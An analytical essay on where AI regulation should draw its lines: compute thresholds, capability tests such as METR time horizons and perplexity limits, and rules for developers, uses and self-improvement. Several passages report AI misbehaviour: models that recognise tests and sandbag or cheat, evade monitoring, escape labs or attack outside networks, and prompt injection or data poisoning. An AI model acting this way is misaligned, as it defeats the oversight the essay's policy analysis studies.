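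David Sacks opposes the draft federal bill, which would set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In October he wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, 24/7 Wall St. reported. On November 30 he added that smaller firms would find compliance costs harder to absorb, which would favour the largest laboratories. He put the training compute of the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

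That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI knew of, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 times the proposed threshold. The Claude models that McCandlish described used less than ten times the threshold, though some were at the frontier. An unreleased model may have reached 10^27 FLOP, but a law that covered only models near that level would miss many of the most capable ones in use.

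Counts of models give a better idea of whom each threshold would cover. They come from separate studies with somewhat different counting rules:

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, estimated | 33 | 2 |
| Start of 2027, forecast | No figure | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028, forecast | 103 to 306 | No figure |
| 2030, forecast | No figure | 235 (61 to 528) |

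The mid-2025 figures come from Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The list also includes 22 models that Epoch AI could not confidently rule out. The 2028 forecast comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the other forecasts come from Epoch AI's 2025 projection.

Only 12 developers trained the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them. Some of the others came from large companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Saudi Aramco, but six came from the start-ups Inflection, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. So in 2025 a threshold of 10^25 already covered some start-ups, but far from most Silicon Valley companies, because most software companies build on other firms' models and never pay for a training run of that size.

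Only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 exceeded the higher threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI placed Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. None of the numerical estimates for OpenAI's or Google's models exceeded 10^26, although Epoch AI gave no figure for several of their newest ones. Because it may have missed every model from those two companies, the threshold was too high to identify the frontier in 2025.

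Sacks's stronger point, about what happens "eventually", also applies to 10^26. If the compute used at the frontier grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in about 17 months, so a threshold of 10^25 covers now roughly what a threshold of 10^26 would cover 17 months later. Consistent with this, 33 models were above 10^25 in mid-2025, and Epoch AI expected about 30 to be above 10^26 some 18 months later. Its median projection for 2030 has 235 models above 10^26, but only 11 models released that year would come within a factor of ten of the largest run.

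These forecasts could be too high or too low. They count notable, publicly known models and treat all versions built on one training run as a single model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more. But Epoch AI made its projection before Anthropic's disclosure and assumed that the largest runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. If other developers have also found ways to improve their models without much larger runs, the number of models above 10^26 at the start of 2027 may be closer to 10 than to 30. That would support Anthropic's argument, since a threshold of 10^26 would miss more of the frontier than expected.

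Sacks is also right that fixed costs are a bigger burden for small firms. Compliance costs of $2 million would add about a tenth to the cost of a $21 million training run, while Anthropic spends $2 million on compute in less than half an hour. But Anthropic's proposal concerns large developers, so its effect on start-ups depends mostly on how the bill defines "large". With a revenue threshold like California's $500 million, a start-up could train a model well above 10^25 FLOP and still avoid the heavier duties. If the bill had no such threshold, it would cover more start-ups each year as computing got cheaper.

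California may eventually rely less on compute for its basic requirements. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that include baseline safety standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators applied those standards to every AI company, start-ups would have duties under California law regardless of the compute threshold.

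## Can capability be measured well enough to carry a legal line?

Instead of using training compute as a proxy, legislators could set a capability threshold, a legal line based on what a model can do in tests. Companies and governments already use or propose several kinds:

| Kind of threshold | A model is above it if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General score | Its overall score passes a fixed value | Common limits based on how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 |
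| Specific dangerous ability | It can do a particular harmful thing | OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyberattacks, in use |
| Position relative to the best models | It matches or exceeds them | "High-impact capabilities" in the EU AI Act, in force |

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the best-known general scores, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The score, called a model's "time horizon", is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR times experts on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same ones, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

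Suppose a model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of five-hour tasks and 20 percent of 25-hour tasks. Its 50 percent time horizon is five hours and its 80 percent time horizon is one hour. METR publishes both measures. A law with a three-hour threshold would cover the model if it used the 50 percent horizon but exempt it if it used the 80 percent horizon. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 80 percent figure is more useful for deciding how much work to give an AI agent without checking it. For misuse, the 50 percent figure or a lower one seems more relevant, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once.

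In March 2025 the best public model had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A fixed threshold would not last long at that rate. If legislators had chosen eight hours in March 2025, a public model would have passed it within about a year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early March 2026.

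Cotra, who works at METR, did not take that number literally. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had guessed how long a human would need. Opus 4.6 also succeeded at most of the tasks, so the results gave little evidence of where its limit lay. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the pace METR reported in November, models would take about 13 months to get from the bottom of that range to the top. A regulator enforcing a 24-hour threshold could not have told whether Opus 4.6 was above or below it. The European Commission, by comparison, accepts a 30 percent error in compute estimates.

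The results also depend on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) revised its task set in January, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A statute that used time horizons would have to either name one version of the test, which could become outdated, or accept each new version, which would let a private organisation change who is covered. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may test a model late or not at all.

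Most of METR's tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check. Models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimisation, but do worse at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model with dangerous knowledge of biology but little skill at programming could have a short time horizon, so a law based on time horizon alone would miss it.

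### Perplexity

Another general score, perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

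In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He expects new and powerful abilities to appear as losses fall to between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know which ones. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

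OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on November 30. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. The proposal is therefore far from a legal rule, but a legislature could use the same measure.

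Perplexity has an advantage over compute. If a developer trains an equally good model with a third of the operations, the compute total falls but the model's perplexity stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a supporter who prefers perplexity for this reason. Researchers can also forecast loss, which determines perplexity, before a large run, so a developer would have some warning before crossing a limit.

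### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered for Anthropic on December 4. He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. To show how much that leaves out, Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's own index of overall ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

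| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A loss limit would therefore have reflected very little of OpenAI's progress over that period. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, criticises AI laws for assuming that larger pre-training runs are how models gain more advanced abilities, and a limit on pre-training loss rests on much the same assumption.

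Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that a developer could, at almost no cost, change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker.

Perplexity can differ even when nobody is cheating, because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of 1/4. If the first model treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity per token is 2, although its prediction is no better. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an uncorrected limit would stop Anthropic sooner. OpenAI employees replied that the correction is not difficult.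 For example, dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same result. The result would still depend on the choice of test text, and companies currently measure loss with their own code. Kaplan therefore thinks outsiders can compare how fast each company's loss is falling, but not the losses themselves.

Davidmanheim still considers perplexity harder to game than most alternatives, unless a developer sabotages its own score. OpenAI published its losses when a low loss was good publicity, but a legal limit would give developers a reason to make their scores worse.

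Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to cause unintended behavior in models. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of simulated environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another problem from Anthropic's reply, which is that companies waiting at the limit could use the time to find better training methods, so progress might jump when the limit rose.

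These objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki also wanted "other measurements". Kaplan suggests three: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last would be hard to use in law. METR examined it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with unusual access to the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator could demand the evidence but would face the same uncertainty about what it meant.

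### Position relative to the best models

The EU's "high-impact capabilities" test sets no fixed score, but it still needs a scale for comparing models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. On that index, the best models improve each year by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A law that covered every model less than a year behind the leader would use a margin of roughly that size.

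If a law covered every model within 10 points of the leader on Anthropic's index, and o3 led with 149, the law would cover o1, at 142.5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 140, but not GPT-4.5, at 137. If another company then released a model that scored 155, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would both drop out, although neither would have become safer. The margin also means little unless the scores are precise. With o3 in the lead, an error of five points could change the status of o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4.5.

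### Dangerous abilities and company ratings

Companies already use thresholds for specific abilities in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle dangerous models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set "High" and "Critical" levels for each area of risk. A model reached Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI committed to having safeguards in place before it released a High model, and to having them during development as well for a Critical model.

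The framework describes these levels in words, so OpenAI has to decide which test results are good enough evidence. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, published independent evidence about both. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

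The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The testers also switched off the models' safeguards. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the test does not show that someone using the public version could break into a real company. Switching off safeguards makes sense for deciding whether a law applies, and the European Commission also ignores a model's refusals when classifying it.

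A lawyer could still dispute whether an undefended simulation is good evidence of what a model can do to a "well-defended real system". OpenAI gave its models the higher rating when that rating triggered only the company's own promises. If it also brought legal duties or a ban on release, a company would have more reason to read the definition narrowly, and a regulator could not adopt the company's rating without checking it.

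### A score that the developer can lower

Developers can also change the ability that a test measures. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. If a law had set a threshold at 85 percent, the change would have taken the model out of the law's scope.

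Removing the material was not necessarily gaming. If the model really is worse at hacking, Moonshot did what the law would have been meant to encourage, much as a bank becomes less dangerous by shrinking. But the previous model had scored only 33 percent, so the new one was still far more capable even with the material removed. Moonshot also published the model's weights in November, so anyone with suitable data can now train it further and might restore some of what Moonshot took out.

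If users can modify a model, a test of the released version may understate the danger. A stricter test would let evaluators train the model on attack material before measuring its performance. This would cost more, and the result would depend on how hard the evaluators tried.

### When the result arrives

A developer can test only a model that already exists, so capability thresholds suit duties that begin at release, such as reporting test results, but not duties to give notice before training or to protect the model's weights from theft during training. OpenAI's promise of safeguards during the development of a Critical model has the same problem, because the company has to predict the model's rating or test unfinished versions.

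An ability may also appear after release. A new tool or better instructions can let users do things with a model that the developer's tests did not reveal, so the model may cross a threshold without any change to its parameters. A law would have to specify whether and how often the developer must repeat the tests.

### Tools, attempts and failure

A test result applies to a model using particular tools, for a particular time and at a particular cost. The same test may produce a different result if the model has more time or a better set of hacking programs. A statute that specifies only that a model "can" break into a network leaves the tools, time and cost undefined.

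The number of attempts also matters. Twelve straight failures on a hacking test would reassure a regulator much more than they should, because they don't show that the model is incapable. A model that succeeds 22 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of failing 12 times in a row. An attacker using such a model would need fewer than five attempts on average, and if each one cost about as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, the total would be under $800.

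A success is easier to interpret than a failure. A model that has broken into a network without help has shown that it can do so under those conditions. Test results are therefore better evidence for regulating a model than for exempting it. A developer that wants to avoid regulation could also easily produce failures by testing with poor tools or giving up early.

### Tests that every model passes

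A test becomes saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It then cannot show which of them is stronger or how much further they have improved. Saturation can happen below a perfect score, as Lee (2026) describes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, contains faulty questions, so no model can reliably reach 100 percent.

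Hacking tests have saturated quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one AI Security Institute test, which simulated a small, weakly defended network. According to Faisal, experts then spent five months building another test, Zero Energy, and OpenAI's models solved it on their first attempts. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

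Saturation is less of a problem for a threshold based on a specific ability than for one based on a general score. If the law depends only on whether a model can break into a network like Zero Energy, the test result remains useful even after every new model passes. But if legislators want to impose heavier duties on stronger models, the test can't distinguish between two models that both succeed every time. And if an ability that was rare when the law passed becomes common, the test would still work, but the law would cover most new models, as a fixed compute threshold eventually does.

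### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. Test results will understate a model's capability if it holds back and overstate it if it finds a way to cheat. Pachocki expects the next generation of models to recognise tests more often and current auditing methods to become less reliable.

Evaluators can look for these distortions. When METR tested GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though the review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading, which made METR more confident in the results. METR relied on OpenAI's cooperation and on being able to read the model's reasoning. A regulator would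 need a legal right to both, and even then models' reasoning might not stay readable.

### The "precursor" traits

Some of these problems come from trying to measure an ability precisely. A legislature can instead describe the ability in general terms, without numbers, but the law might then cover much more than the legislature intended.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with a listed "precursor" trait, and it would pause advanced AI development. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the traits describe systems people already use.

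A legal definition that names a capability without a required level of performance can easily leave room for dispute over which models it covers. A hypothetical law might apply to any AI "able to conduct AI research". Both sides of a court case could cite METR's results, one to argue that models conduct research and the other to argue that they help with it. Models match skilled humans at many of the coding tasks that research involves, but none designed an evaluation that METR's staff thought useful.

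Over-inclusion also does more damage in a ban than in a reporting law. If vague wording covers an ordinary coding assistant, a duty to report incidents gives its developer some unnecessary paperwork, while a ban forces the developer to withdraw the product. The bill's supporters may not think the traits are too broad, since they also want to pause advanced development. But a legislator who wants to ban only future superintelligence would need narrower language.

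In November Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This ban would be narrower, but it would also need a threshold, because AI already does part of the work of building AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's redacted study suggested AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Kaplan says the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight". That test depends on whether people still supervise the AI rather than on how much it contributes, and a regulator could check for supervision by examining a company's procedures as well as its test results.

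### The case for using imperfect tests

Supporters of capability thresholds can accept most of these criticisms. They answer that legislators want to know whether a model can help someone attack a power company, and that even a flawed hacking test is better evidence of that than an exact count of training operations. A hacking test could also catch frontier models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as some of Anthropic's were.

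The tests also don't have to be precise for models far from the line. The AI Security Institute didn't need a confidence interval to distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol, which never broke into Zero Energy, from GPT-6 Astra, which always did. Precision matters for models near the line, which is also where lawyers dispute other legal thresholds.

Other regulators use tests they know are flawed. The Federal Reserve's 2022 stress tests did not cover the rise in interest rates that ruined Silicon Valley Bank, but that is a reason to add scenarios rather than abandon the tests. Car regulators have also dealt with products that detect when they are being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that reduced emissions only when it detected a laboratory test. The EU kept its emission limits and added tests on ordinary roads.

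The comparison with cars is limited because emissions inspectors know which gases to measure. Nobody has a complete list of the dangerous things a general-purpose model might do, and people may find new uses for it after release, so even an honest test can cover only the dangers that someone thought of. Mowshowitz similarly says that perplexity misses at least half the picture but is still highly useful.

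How far the law can rely on a test therefore depends on what it does with the result. If a model shows a dangerous ability under published conditions, that is a strong reason to require its developer to add safeguards, and the developer can contest the conditions. A model's failure to show the ability is a much weaker reason to exempt it, particularly when its developer ran the test.

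## Should the line fall on developers, uses or activities instead of models?

Compute totals and capability scores describe a model, but a company can cause harm with a model it has never released. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor tests of its models. OpenAI has acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models got access to outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). If the allegations are right, the main problem was the company's security and supervision, which measuring the models more precisely would not have revealed.

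### Covering the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published the paper. Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House science office.

They compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through a failure in its own processes, and American law regulates banks largely as firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, and give examples of risks that rules about individual models would miss:

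- A developer guards a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it.
- An employee whom the developer failed to vet sabotages its safety systems.
- Hundreds of small models, each trained with little compute, work together as one powerful system.
- A developer has a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that does, and the two are dangerous only in combination.

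Internal use adds to these risks. If a developer uses a flawed model to monitor its security or train other models, the flaw can spread well beyond the original model.

Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one must specify how much change makes a model new. A law about the company could instead require regular reports on dangerous abilities in any of its models, with an extra report before a decision likely to increase those abilities substantially. If the law applied only to developers that had found a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for one, but covering companies based on size would avoid this because they couldn't gain an exemption by not looking.

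### Choosing a trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must aim at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. A company could apply the spending test to its budget before training anything. But the description of the research is a standard rather than a rule, so companies spending close to $1 billion could argue about which projects fit it.

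The amount is only an illustration. Legislators could count spending on compute alone, or combine several tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid, in which the law would cover all of a company's risky activities if the company trained one model with 10^26 operations or with $100 million of compute.

California's SB 53 comes close to this hybrid. According to the legislature's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But this duty applies to frontier models, so it could miss a system of small models, each below the compute threshold. A research-spending test could also cover a well-funded start-up whose sales are too low to trigger California's heavier duties.

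A spending trigger might need updating almost as often as a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need updating much less often, because companies change more slowly than models, but Anthropic's spending on computing has grown quickly. The company spent $433 million on computing in 2023, so it would have been below a $1 billion trigger unless its other research costs exceeded $567 million. By late 2026 it was spending almost ten times the trigger on computing in a single quarter, although some of that went to serving customers. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate, such spending rises tenfold in about 20 months, compared with about 17 for training compute at the frontier.

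Their argument works better for the list of companies than for the dollar amount. They count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States. A threshold well below those companies' spending but above everyone else's could last some years, until smaller companies' spending reached it.

### Cases near the edge

An efficient laboratory that spent $400 million a year, including about $210 million on a training run slightly above 10^26 operations, would be a frontier developer in California but fall far below the $1 billion trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that special rules for the largest developers might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to companies behind the frontier, though they would still want those rules. A separate regime could cover the smaller companies if there were few of them. Otherwise, governments might have to restrict who can possess or use powerful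 models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure against attack, but say they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

The sample definition contains no geographical limit, so a Chinese laboratory that spent $2 billion would meet it. But American officials would struggle to inspect or fine the laboratory if it had no American business. If it had also published its model's weights, regulating it would not control what people did with copies they had already downloaded. A compute threshold has the same weaknesses.

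A company could not avoid a spending threshold by renting compute instead of buying it, because rental bills count as spending. Donated compute is harder to classify. A laboratory that spends $600 million in cash and receives $500 million worth of compute from an investor has used $1.1 billion in resources, but could argue that it spent only $600 million. A statute could rule out that argument by counting donated compute at its market price.

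A company could also divide $1.2 billion of research spending among three subsidiaries, each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already deal with such schemes. For example, courts can disregard a company's separate legal identity when its owners abuse it, and bank regulators use tests of common control. With so few companies at the frontier, such evasion would also be easy to notice. SB 53 directly addresses the problem by adding affiliates' revenue together.

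These remedies would not cover a genuine spin-off. If a group of researchers leaves with independent funding and knowledge of the parent's best training methods, neither company controls the other, and the new one is another efficient small laboratory.

At the other extreme, a large company may do nothing especially dangerous. The sample definition would exclude a carmaker that spends $5 billion on self-driving software, because the software is not general-purpose. But it would cover a company that spends $1.2 billion on a general-purpose model, even if a better model were available free. How much this matters depends on the duties the law imposes, which Ball and Ramakrishnan say could range from public disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. Disclosure would be a modest burden, but a company facing constant inspections would have as much reason to sue as MetLife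 did. The law could exempt companies with weak models, but regulators would then have to go back to measuring capability.

### Regulating the use

Use-based laws apply when someone uses an AI system for a listed purpose, regardless of who built it or how much compute they used. The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes hiring, credit scoring and the evaluation of students. The Act gives duties to both the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. American states have considered similar laws on automated decisions about jobs, loans and other services, and Colorado enacted one in 2024.

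Supporters argue that these laws leave developers free to experiment. They also suit harms that depend on context, since a wrong answer matters more in a loan decision than in a holiday plan. And they work in some cases where a spending trigger fails. If a bank uses a foreign open-weight model to assess borrowers, regulators can deal with the bank even if they can't reach the developer.

But the bank may be unable to fix the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection is that some of the most worrying risks, such as a tendency to deceive people, arise during training. Users generally cannot detect or remove these traits, and may be the victims. It would make little sense to ask a company for a plan to stop its AI system from blackmailing it if only the developer could change the system. A use-based law may also apply too late if someone steals the model before anyone uses it, or if the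 model causes damage during the developer's tests. Legislators must also foresee which uses will be dangerous, which is hard when users keep finding new ones.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think use-based laws can burden far more people. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered seriously until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that made decisions with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to jobs, banking, healthcare and other services. The bill's definition of a decision was so broad that it could have covered small steps towards the final one. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this employer as a small business, but they also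 say the bill exempted small businesses, so a larger employer is a better example.

Much of this burden came from the bill's wording. A law that covered only systems that accept or reject an applicant would not apply to the job advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that assessments may be reasonable when an insurer or a bank uses AI for final decisions. They do not measure what any use-based law has cost, so their argument is stronger against broad definitions of a decision than against use-based regulation in general. Their argument about timing is harder to answer, because a list of uses gives a regulator no authority over a laboratory until it puts its model to a listed use.

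### Regulating self-improvement

A law can also target an activity inside the laboratory, and recursive self-improvement has become the leading example. The recommendations that the Governor of California published in November 2026 would let the state cap it. The announcement describes self-improvement as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input".

California legislators introduced several bills on December 7. Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Bonta sponsors, would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing between safety work and making models more capable. Independent evaluators would check the reports. According to Focal News, the bill would also cap the share of computing power a company could devote to recursive self-improvement and make it wait before using a new model internally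 to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter.

A second account, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), instead describes the limits as powers available only after certain findings, for example that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. A permanent cap needs a workable definition of self-improvement from the first day. If the office can act only after a finding, it can study what a laboratory is doing before deciding how to restrict it.

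Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a temporary pause on developing the technology. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a wider package that would also set safety standards and require plans for shutting down unsafe AI. The Assure Act would extend California's rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

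In September, *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. A criminal law needs an especially clear definition, because a researcher has to know which experiment would be an offence.

Becker said his bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, which he did not name. The bill therefore regulates an activity, but only at certain companies. Ranking laboratories keeps the number covered constant as AI advances, but officials would need a way to measure speed. The sixth-fastest laboratory would have no cap even if it were almost as fast as the fifth, and it could become more dangerous without entering the top five if its rivals advanced as quickly.

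### What would count as self-improvement?

AI already does much of the work in leading laboratories. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged into its systems (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. A law that covered any laboratory where AI wrote most of the code would already cover Anthropic. If the law covered only AI that worked "without human input", a laboratory could avoid it by having one person approve one step.

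Regulators could examine several kinds of conduct between these extremes:

| Conduct | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes code | Records of who or what wrote each change | Routine code counts as much as a new training method |
| AI chooses and starts experiments | Logs of each computing job | People can approve jobs without examining them |
| AI research uses a share of the company's compute | Computing records and project labels | The company chooses the labels |
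| A new model begins work inside the company | Dates of completion and first internal use | The law has to define a new model |

Regulators could partly correct for careless approvals by checking how many experiments each reviewer approves. Someone who approves 600 in an eight-hour day spends an average of 48 seconds on each. That is probably too little for a serious review of a new training method, though it may be enough for small variations on an experiment the reviewer already understands. Regulators could also ask how often reviewers reject proposals and whether they see the results before the next large training run begins.

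Another limitation of a cap on the share of compute is that the permitted work grows as a laboratory adds chips. If a laboratory has 100,000 chips and may use 20 percent of them for self-improvement, it can use 20,000. If it has 400,000 chips a year later, it can use 80,000. Officials could lower the percentage at each quarterly review, but they would have to anticipate the growth. The cap would also allow the laboratory with the most chips to do the most self-improvement.

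Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and a statute would have to define it. If a company uses a rival's model to design its own next model, no model has improved itself, but research may speed up just as much. A ban limited to models that build their own successors would not cover this case. A ban on using any AI to improve another would cover it, but would also apply to a university that used a coding assistant to train a small classifier.

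Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to separate self-improvement from routine development and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. The second question is easier to turn into law. A law could require laboratories to keep logs whenever AI agents run experiments, but to obtain outside approval only when agents choose the design of a large training run. Regulators would not need to settle exactly where self-improvement begins, but they would need staff who could interpret a laboratory's records. IFP, a think tank, recommends giving the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and having it write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in capability.

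### Counting the people who depend on a provider

Legislators could also define an important AI provider by how many others rely on it, much as European and British authorities identify critical technology suppliers to banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies. An attacker could hide instructions in web pages that its agents read, or plant material in its training data that makes it malfunction later. Such an attack could do great damage through the organisations that depend on the system, even if the model were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by itself.

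A count of users, such as the EU's count of business users, is a poor measure of dependence, because people who ask a chatbot for recipes can switch to another the same day. As with critical suppliers to banks, a regulator would need to know which essential tasks rely on the model and how long it would take to replace. It should also ask whether the customer has tested a replacement. Records from past outages would help, because they show which services stopped.

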